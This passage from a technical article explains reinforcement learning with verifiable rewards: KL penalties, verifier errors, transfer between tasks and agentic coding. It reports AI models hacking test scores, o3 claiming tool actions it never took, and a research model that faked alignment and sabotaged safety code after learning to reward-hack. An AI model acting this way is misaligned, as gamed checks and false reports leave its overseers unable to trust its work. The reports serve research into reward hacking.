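Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the minimal reward design in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, an open reproduction of R1-Zero, "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". The reward is 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no extra points for format.

They also left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their program couldn't check reliably, so the claim covers only the remaining problems. DeepSeek kept about 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. If a model can work out 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 40% right on average, and half of its rewards are for guesses. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes rewriting such questions to remove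 the options.

### What happened to the KL penalty

In his third lecture, Lambert attributes the removal of the KL penalty in RLVR to more reliable rewards. Several recipes have dropped it, but their papers give other reasons.

| Recipe | KL term | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | Better results, less computation and less tuning |
| *Magistral* | None | The policy moves far away regardless, and the reference copy costs computation |
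| *DAPO* | None | Training on long reasoning can move the policy far from its start |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Coefficient of 0.001, with a new reference policy every 400 steps | Replacing the reference balances exploration and stability |

The published objective for DeepSeek-R1 contains a KL term, and the report gives its coefficient for both R1-Zero and the first RL stage of R1. This contradicts Lambert's lecture, which gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a recipe that drops the reference model altogether. In his fifth lecture, Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as recipes without the KL penalty, and the papers on the first two confirm this.

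DeepSeek's penalty was very weak, though. With $\beta = 0.001$, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct response over a wrong one by $e^{1000}$. R1-Zero's reference policy also changed about 25 times during training. The penalty could slow changes to the policy, but it did not require the policy to stay close to the original model.

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found the same pattern with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model.

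Their 32-billion-parameter model can also be roughly compared with one that DeepSeek trained from the same base model, using the usual KL coefficient of 0.001. The model trained without a KL term scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's scored 47.0% and 91.6%. The two teams used different algorithms and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, but a very small penalty seems to matter little for mathematics.

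The results are different for models that also handle images or video. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learned faster on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, and was ahead for most of training, but its score later fell while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model also did better on general tests throughout. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting.

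These findings suggest that a KL penalty in RLVR mainly stabilises training and preserves existing abilities. None of the developers who dropped the penalty did so because they had shown that their verifier was free of errors, so we can infer little from its removal about how safe verifiable rewards are.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects.

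The response that reaches the correct answer, 77, from a wrong list of primes is a false positive only if the goal includes sound reasoning.

A verifier with a low false positive rate can still reward many wrong responses. Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, it rewards the 20 correct ones and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so one in six rewarded responses is wrong.

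With the same verifier, the share of wrong responses among those rewarded depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| Problems solved | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Share of rewards for wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.95% | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 1% | 1% |

False positives are therefore most harmful on hard problems, where correct responses are rare. Developers who keep only problems of medium difficulty avoid some of this harm. But they measure difficulty with the same verifier, so a problem that the model never solves can look moderately hard if enough wrong responses pass.

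Verifiers for code can accept wrong responses because they run a limited number of tests. Mistral's verifier picks 20 tests at random for each problem and uses the same ones for every response in a group. A program that fails on 2% of possible inputs passes 20 independent random tests with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Tests that target typical mistakes would catch more faulty programs.

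If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the verifier makes both kinds of error, because it rejects every correct response and accepts one wrong answer. To find such problems, Mistral sampled 16 responses per problem from a model already trained with RL and removed problems where most responses agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. This filter could also remove problems where the reference is correct but the model consistently makes the same mistake, and those problems might be especially useful for training.

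Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems, kept 501,000 after removing those that were incomplete or hard to check, and trained on the 38,000 that remained after filtering for difficulty and suspect answers. For code, it discarded tests on which known solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed with one another but not with the test's expected output, it replaced that output with their most common result.

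### Random errors

Suppose the verifier makes its mistakes at random, independently of what the response contains. If $p$ is the probability that a response is correct, and FP and FN are the two error rates, then

$$P(\text{reward} = 1) = (1-\text{FN})\,p + \text{FP}\,(1-p) = \text{FP} + (1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN})\,p.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the expected reward is $0.05 + 0.85p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. The constant 0.05 has zero gradient, so it doesn't affect the average update. The factor 0.85 shrinks the average update by 15% but doesn't change its direction. The errors also add noise, so the model needs more responses to learn the same thing.

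*Checking the Checkers* gives the same factor, $1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$. When it is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. At zero, the reward is unrelated to correctness, as when a coin flip decides it. Below zero, training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this boundary and reproduces it in experiments with programming tasks.

If we know the error rates, we can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The first replaces the reward $R$ with one that is right on average:

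$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}}.$$

With the rates above, an accepted response gets 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.06. A correct response passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 1. A wrong response passes 5% of the time, so its average reward is 0.

The second correction requires only the false negative rate. For example, we can weight every accepted response by 0.1 and every rejected response by −0.9. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −0.85 for wrong ones, so the update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier.

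Both corrections improved mathematical reasoning with artificial and real verifier errors, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent. Cai and colleagues also estimate the false negative rate during training by rechecking some rejected responses.

### Why systematic errors do more harm

A real verifier's mistakes usually repeat, so the model can learn to produce responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls such a response a hack and points out that the training objective is simply the probability of acceptance. The objective therefore doesn't distinguish a hack from a correct response.

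In the one-in-six example, suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses to a single prompt are correct, and that we train to the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$. If a wrong response has a 5% chance of passing each time the verifier checks it, a correct response earns 0.95 more on average than a wrong one. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{9.5}$, so the trained policy is correct 99.97% of the time.

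Suppose instead that the verifier always accepts the same 5% of wrong responses and always rejects the others. The accepted wrong responses earn the same reward as the correct ones, so both become more likely by the same factor, and correct responses remain five times as likely as accepted wrong ones. The trained policy earns a reward almost every time but is correct only 83% of the time, and further training can't improve this.

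If the reference policy solves a problem in 0.1% of its responses and gets a wrong answer accepted in 1%, the trained policy solves it in 9% of its responses and gets a wrong answer accepted in the other 91%.

In both cases, the model still gives more correct answers than before training. This always holds for the best policy if the verifier has no false negatives, because no response can get a higher reward than a correct one. Actual training can do worse because it samples and reinforces common responses more often, so a frequent hack can crowd out a rare correct solution. A hack that works on many prompts is also reinforced on all of them, and can spread to problems the model used to solve.

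The title of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) names three possible effects of systematic errors. The paper notes that earlier studies of random errors could predict the course of training from the overall error rates. Those rates are not enough to predict it when the model can learn to trigger or avoid particular errors. In the examples above, random and systematic errors have the same false positive rate but lead to very different policies.

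Systematic false negatives are sometimes harmless. A verifier that always rejects "seventy-seven" trains the model to write 77, and users lose little. It is worse if a verifier rejects every solution that uses a valid but unusual method, because the model will stop using that method. If the reference answer is wrong, training on that problem favours a wrong answer, even if the verifier is very accurate on average.

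### Rules or a model as the verifier

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based and model-based verifiers for mathematical reasoning, both on fixed sets of responses and during RL. The rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers, especially those from stronger policies. The model-based verifiers were more accurate on the fixed responses but more vulnerable to reward hacking during RL, which raised the training reward without a matching improvement in the policy's actual performance.

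Raychev and colleagues similarly found that more accurate judges of stories were often worse to train against. A language model that reads free text can also make mistakes on many more kinds of input than a program that compares two numbers, so the policy has more errors to exploit.

The paper recommends rules where they have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, which is five sixths in the earlier example. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Where rules miss too many correct answers, a hybrid can help, for instance by having a model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. The paper also found that verifiers that output a judgement directly were substantially more robust than those that generate text before judging.

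Models can also exploit simple rules. In the experiments on visual-spatial reasoning, some responses earned the format reward without any reasoning between the tags. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by adding more empty tags. Each rule checked a visible feature that usually accompanies reasoning, and the model learned to produce that feature without the reasoning. Hu and colleagues had warned that complicated reward functions could allow this kind of exploitation. A simpler reward gives the model fewer ways to exploit it, but also covers less of what people want from an answer.

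### Cheating by finished models

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that had learned to use tools through RL. Lambert's post in Interconnects collects early reports about it. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, found that o3 could complete longer tasks independently than other models, but also tended to hack the test scores. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't.

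Lambert suggests that the training process may sometimes have accepted a made-up tool call as real and successful. A few such false positives might be enough for the model to repeat the behaviour. He also suggests that OpenAI may have added language-model judges to its checks of mathematics and code. Both explanations are speculation, and in the second, the problem would come from the judges, whose rewards are less strictly verifiable than those RLVR normally uses.

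Lambert also writes that this over-optimisation makes models worse at explaining themselves but not at achieving outcomes. METR's observation fits this less well, because a model can hack its way to a high score without achieving the intended outcome. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like o3, showed many signs of reward hacking, especially with code.

By 2026, cheating could determine the result of an evaluation. In June, METR published its measurements of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours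 as unreliable with its current tasks.

Such an evaluation shows that a finished model cheats, but not which part of its training caused the cheating. Developers combine pretraining, imitation, learned rewards and verifiable rewards, and a model could learn about cheating from any of them. The test's wording may also encourage cheating. Identifying the cause requires training models under different conditions and comparing them.

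### Can reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model general knowledge about reward hacking, either through extra training on artificial documents or through the prompt. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training whose rewards they knew could be hacked.

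As expected, the model learned to hack these tasks. When it did, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

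After ordinary RLHF with chat prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently. RLHF with more varied prompts worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking.

A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking the task was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think the model associates cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that permission to cheat weakens this association. Inoculation can limit the spread of misbehaviour, but it doesn't fix the reward, which the model can still earn with code that doesn't work.

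The researchers taught the model about hacking and chose tasks they knew it could hack. The experiment is good evidence that hacking a verifiable reward can cause wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers try to remove such tasks and the model may not find the hacks on its own.

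## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

In Anthropic's experiment, cheating on coding tasks spread to behaviour that training had never rewarded. Developers who use RLVR hope that useful skills spread too, because a program can't check the answers to most of what people ask a language model. It can check a sum of the primes below 20, but not an explanation of opportunity cost or a letter to a landlord.

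RLHF developers can avoid much of this problem. A reward model scores answers to almost any prompt, so they can train on prompts like the ones users write. RLVR developers have to train where a verifier works and hope for improvement elsewhere:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{train}},\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right], \qquad J_{\text{use}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{use}},\, y \sim \pi}\left[r^*(x,y)\right],$$

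where $r^*$ is the quality users care about. Over-optimisation comes from the difference between $r$ and $r^*$. Poor generalisation comes from the difference between $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{use}}$, and it can occur even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

"Generalisation" can refer to three different tests of a model trained on problems like the primes prompt:

- **New problems of the same kind.** The model has to add up the primes below 50 (328).
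- **Harder problems.** The model has to solve a competition problem about primes.
- **Different kinds of task.** The model has to write a program or explain opportunity cost.

Gains from training can fail to carry over even to new problems of the same kind. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues with competition problems, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450, but by only 3 on held-out ones. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the problems the model had practised.

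### Held-out levels in classical RL

Classical RL researchers often didn't test whether training carried over to other tasks. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) notes that the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) criticises the popular Atari benchmark because agents can do well on it without generalising meaningfully.

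Several studies in 2018 tested agents on levels they had not trained on. According to Cobbe and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used randomly generated mazes and found that agents could easily memorise specific levels. Common precautions, such as random starts, often failed to prevent this. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level, but often did worse than random play on others.

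Cobbe and colleagues measured how many levels an agent needs. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many as they like. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, whatever the number of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, in training and on new levels:

| Training levels | Three-layer network: training / new | Deeper network: training / new |
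|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks scored about 33 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The deeper network almost closed this gap with 4,000 training levels, while the smaller one needed about four times as many. In a maze game, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000. Standard methods from supervised learning, such as altering the images during training, reduced overfitting, but adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more.

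*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Procgen, the successor to CoinRun, which has 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays levels from the full range. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), leading algorithms such as PPO show significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games.

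These agents had to learn everything from their training levels, including what an obstacle looks like. A pretrained language model has already learned a lot of mathematics and code, so a few thousand problems may be enough to improve how it uses them. Each test also stayed within one game, so none measured whether mastering CoinRun made an agent better at chess. That kind of transfer is closer to what people hope for from RLVR.

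### Transfer from preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), especially when the inputs differed more from the training data. But RLHF made the model's outputs much less varied.

More recent work tests transfer between very different tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, taken from competition mathematics, questions on many subjects, or open-ended chat. A verifier or a reward model scored the responses. The table shows scores in percent:

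| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
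| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training with a reward model improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Among the tests in the table, training with the verifier was clearly better only on AIME, the hardest mathematics test. It also scored higher on MBPP, a second coding test (61.1% against 56.4%). Mathematics training improved chat only about half as much as chat training did.

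Chat training also improved pass@k on AIME at every number of attempts up to 32. Even if reward-model training made the model's answers less varied, the model could still find correct solutions within 32 attempts.

RL probably brought out coding skills the model already had, rather than teaching it to program from 5,000 chat prompts. After training on only 1,000 of them, its HumanEval score had already risen to 83.5%, while its AlpacaEval 2 score had reached 34.8% and kept rising with more prompts. Random rewards did something similar for mathematics in another Qwen model, so a run with random rewards on chat prompts would have been a useful control, but none of the eight main configurations included one.

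### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL with a verifier. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a street-navigation task, then tested it with changed rules or images.

In the card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings count as 10. With a jack, 6, 5 and 3, a correct answer is 10 + 6 + 5 + 3. The test prompt sets the jack's value to 11, so the old sum makes 25 and the model needs a different answer, such as 11 + 6 × 3 − 5. In the navigation task, the researchers replaced compass directions with "left" and "right".

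SFT and RL started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal computation. The navigation scores under new directions measure accuracy per step.

| Change at test time | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
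| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the title overstates these results. In the card game with new card values, RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The model could also try several times and read the verifier's comments after each attempt. In a separate test at equal computation, RL's gain under the new card values was 6 points with ten attempts but 0.5 with one, which is all that most RLVR allows.

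RL also depended on SFT. Without SFT first, the Llama model gave rambling answers and did not improve with RL. But RL could not restore performance under new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the collapse after SFT mainly to models failing to follow the changed instructions, rather than to a lack of skill at the task. A model that still answers 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 can do arithmetic but ignores the sentence about jacks. This is still a failure, but more varied instructions in the training data might fix it.

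### From mathematics to other subjects

Changed card values are still a variation on the same task. Huan, Li and colleagues tested transfer across subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that many with strong mathematics scores had not improved in other subjects. Models trained with RL transferred their gains more consistently than models trained with SFT.

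Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base themselves, using only mathematics problems. For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger model. For RL, it received a reward for correct answers. Each score below is the average of four tests:

| Tests | Before | SFT on a teacher's reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
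| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.

RL's advantage over SFT was largest on tasks that need little reasoning, where SFT made performance much worse. For example, accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT but was 70.0% after RL.

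Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on other tests as a percentage of the average relative gain on mathematics. For transfer from mathematics to other reasoning tests after RL, they report an index of 79.6. Almost nine tenths of the total relative gain on those tests comes from the planning test ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. RL on mathematics still helped with science and code, but much less than it helped with mathematics.

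In a lecture, Lambert reports that RL on text alone, after multimodal training, also improves performance on vision tasks. He cites MiMo-VL and Magistral but gives no scores. Chu and colleagues found that RL on the image version of the card game also made their model better at recognising the cards, while more SFT made it worse.

### Did RL have more data?

These comparisons may have put SFT at a disadvantage. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL usually trains on several responses per problem, while SFT often uses only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL with eight responses per problem raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse.

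The researchers then gave SFT more data. SFT on about 39,000 correct responses, as many as RL had produced, came close to RL's performance on other tasks. SFT on 138,000 responses, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers, matched it. The researchers suggest that the wrong responses helped because they still contain correct steps. Larger datasets also contained more of the rarer solution methods, which the trained models used in other subjects.

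Training on the best SFT data beat RL, but 90% of that data came from a model already trained with RL. The other 10% came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

It may matter that responses from the RL-trained model resemble what the original model would have written. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, it can reach 100% by dropping its wrong responses and keeping the correct ones in their old proportions. The KL divergence from the original model is then

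$$\log\frac{1}{0.25} \approx 1.4 \text{ nats}.$$

Now suppose SFT trains the model to copy one 100-token solution from a teacher, and the original model gave each of its tokens a probability of 0.6. Copying it every time would mean a divergence of

$$100 \log\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 51 \text{ nats}.$$

In practice, SFT uses many solutions and stops earlier, but it can still move the model much further than necessary. Huan and colleagues found a lower KL divergence after RL than after SFT, but their measurements of the models' internal states are less conclusive. On tasks that need little reasoning, these states shifted almost as much after RL (36.9) as after SFT on the teacher's reasoning (38.2), although the test scores were very different.

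### Forgetting and negative transfer

A smaller change in the policy does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained image-and-text models on a sequence of tasks, and both RL and SFT made them worse at earlier tasks. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when it used RL to train robot-control models on a sequence of tasks. It attributes this partly to learning from the model's own actions and to the large pretrained model, and reports that removing any one of the factors it identified brought forgetting back.

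The effect also varies between models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models with RL on several tasks about their own behaviour, then tested their general knowledge and reasoning with MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 46.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 74.3% to 69.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.6% to 68.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both drops are larger than Llama's gain, though the paper calls them modest.

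*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares transfer between four domains using statistical guarantees of accuracy instead of raw scores. In nine of twelve pairs, training in one domain improved the guarantee in another. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on something else. Transfer was worst from database queries to mathematics.

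Small declines in test scores can be noise. In the study by Yin and colleagues, training with a verifier on questions from many subjects lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 43.4% to 38.9%. That is a difference of nine questions out of 198, and the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 percentage points.

### Why transfer is hard to measure

A base model may get an answer right but present it in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. RL on any task can correct this, and the higher score then looks like transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples and then tested it on MATH-500. The score rose from 13% to 55% after SFT and to 65% after RLVR. According to the paper, the base model scored low largely because it didn't follow the answer template. The 10 points gained from RLVR are therefore better evidence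 of transfer than the full 52-point rise.

Format may also distort the comparison by Hou and colleagues. Their base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would achieve, since most questions have ten options. It scored 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Even a model that had forgotten the subject would score higher than 1.1% by guessing, so most of the SFT model's answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong form. Yin and colleagues checked for this problem on MATH-500 and found that only 1.8% of their base model's responses had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so format explains little of their 8-point gain.

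Contamination, or test problems in the pretraining data, is harder to rule out. Suppose a model saw half of a test's problems in pretraining and recalls their answers 60% of the time. If training on something else raises that to 90%, its score rises by 15 points even if its reasoning hasn't improved. This is a realistic concern for MATH-500, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many of the test's problems from partial text.

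CoinRun didn't have this problem. Even the agent trained on unlimited levels saw only about 2 million of more than 4 billion, so it almost certainly had never seen the test levels. To avoid the problem with a language model, researchers can generate new questions or use an exam published after the model's release. Yin and colleagues include the 2026 AIME, which is newer than Qwen3, but they average its score with those of two older exams.

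Most of the studies above rely on Qwen, and contamination is one reason to test several model families. Yin and colleagues also tested a Llama model and report the same pattern. Chu and colleagues found that Llama couldn't learn their card game through RL without SFT, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model without SFT. A result from one family may therefore depend on that family's pretraining data.

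### More checkable tasks or softer rewards

Collecting checkable tasks from more fields is one way to make training less narrow. Lambert says Xiaomi trained its MiMo model with RL in several domains to avoid over-optimising for a single type of task. General-Reasoner, which Yin and colleagues use for comparison, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 230,000 questions from many subjects and used a small language model to compare each final answer with a reference answer.

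This keeps the reward tied to a known answer, but it leaves out qualities the answer check doesn't measure, such as clarity or tone. General-Reasoner scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the model that Yin and colleagues trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, so collecting 46 times as many prompts brought no visible benefit for chat.

The alternative is to reward uncheckable tasks directly, using a reward model, a rubric or a model judge. In the same study, training on chat prompts with a reward model brought the AlpacaEval 2 score to 61.2% and took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with 1,500 for General-Reasoner. The 27 hours exclude training the reward model itself, which required a large set of preferences.

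Softer rewards lack the safeguard of a known answer. The training reward and the test score both came from language models, which may share preferences that people don't have. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. Yin and colleagues did not have people compare the answers.

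Developers can combine the two remedies, but the order matters. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on mathematics and chat, one after the other. Training in the second domain usually reduced performance in the first, and training in the first could limit later gains in the second. The paper links these effects to entropy, which usually falls during mathematics training and rises during chat training.

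Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics first and chat second avoided most of this interference. The resulting model scored 83.2% on MATH-500, the best result of any 4-billion-parameter model they trained with RL, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they trained on chat first, the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

They also trained on both kinds of prompt together. When the reward model scored everything, the trained model reached 78.6% on MATH-500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Using a stricter verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH-500 score by 2.4 points, to 81.0%, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat, by 7.5 points, to 46.5%.

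## What changes when the model uses tools and acts over many turns?

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered each prompt once. A coding assistant, by contrast, opens files, runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. Using RL to train a model for this kind of work is called agentic training, and it brings back the state transitions that single-turn training lacks.

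### One coding task, turn by turn

Suppose a software project contains the faulty function from the second section, which should add up the primes below $n$ but misses 2 because it checks only odd numbers. The model receives a bug report that the totals are too low. It can edit files and run the project's three tests.

| Turn | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | $n = 2$ passes; $n = 10$ gives 15 instead of 17; $n = 20$ gives 75 instead of 77 | 0 |
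| 2 | Edit the function so that the total starts at 2 | "File saved" | 0 |
| 3 | Run the tests | $n = 10$ and $n = 20$ pass; $n = 2$ now gives 2 instead of 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Edit the function so that it adds 2 only if $n$ is greater than 2 | "File saved" | 0 |
| 5 | Run the tests | All three pass | 0 |
| 6 | Declare the task finished | None | 1 |

An action is everything the model writes in one turn, including its reasoning and the command. The observation is the text the software returns. The state is the condition of the whole machine, including its files, installed packages and running programs. After turn 6, a verifier runs its own copy of the tests on the finished project and returns a single reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, likewise defines the result of a rollout as the final state of the environment.

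The faulty edit at turn 2 changed what the model saw at turn 3. In single-turn training, that version of the function would have been the final answer and received no reward. With more turns, the model could read the new error and fix the function. But an early mistake can also mislead the model. If it had deleted the failing test at turn 4, its next test run would have shown no failures, and it would have finished with a function that still fails the verifier's copy of the test. Some mistakes are permanent, as in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a box in a corner stays there for the rest of the game.

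### A partly observed environment

The model in this example never sees the whole state. Another file may depend on the function, for instance, and the model won't know unless it looks. Researchers therefore describe agentic training as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey, contrast it with single-turn training, which they treat as an MDP with one step and a certain outcome. In the agentic case, they write

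$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = O(s_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation. The objective is again the expected sum of discounted rewards over many steps, as in classical RL.

The survey also divides actions into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and commands, which can change it or retrieve information. This division suits reasoning that only the model reads, but it suits a message to a user less well because the user's reply may depend on its exact wording.

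Transitions can be random, as when a test needs a network connection that sometimes fails, but they don't have to be. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both assume deterministic transitions. The second paper's example is a text game in which the player types "go south" and reads that there is a garden ahead, which describes only a small part of the game's world. Even a deterministic environment can look random to the model, because the same command may give different results depending on a file the model hasn't seen.

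Because the state is hidden, the policy must choose each action from the history of earlier actions and observations. That history may be too long for the model to read at once. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the model sees only the two most recent steps, so at turn 5 of the coding task it would no longer see the original test results. Composer 2 instead writes summaries of its work and continues from them. Training gives the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so a summary that loses essential information becomes less likely.

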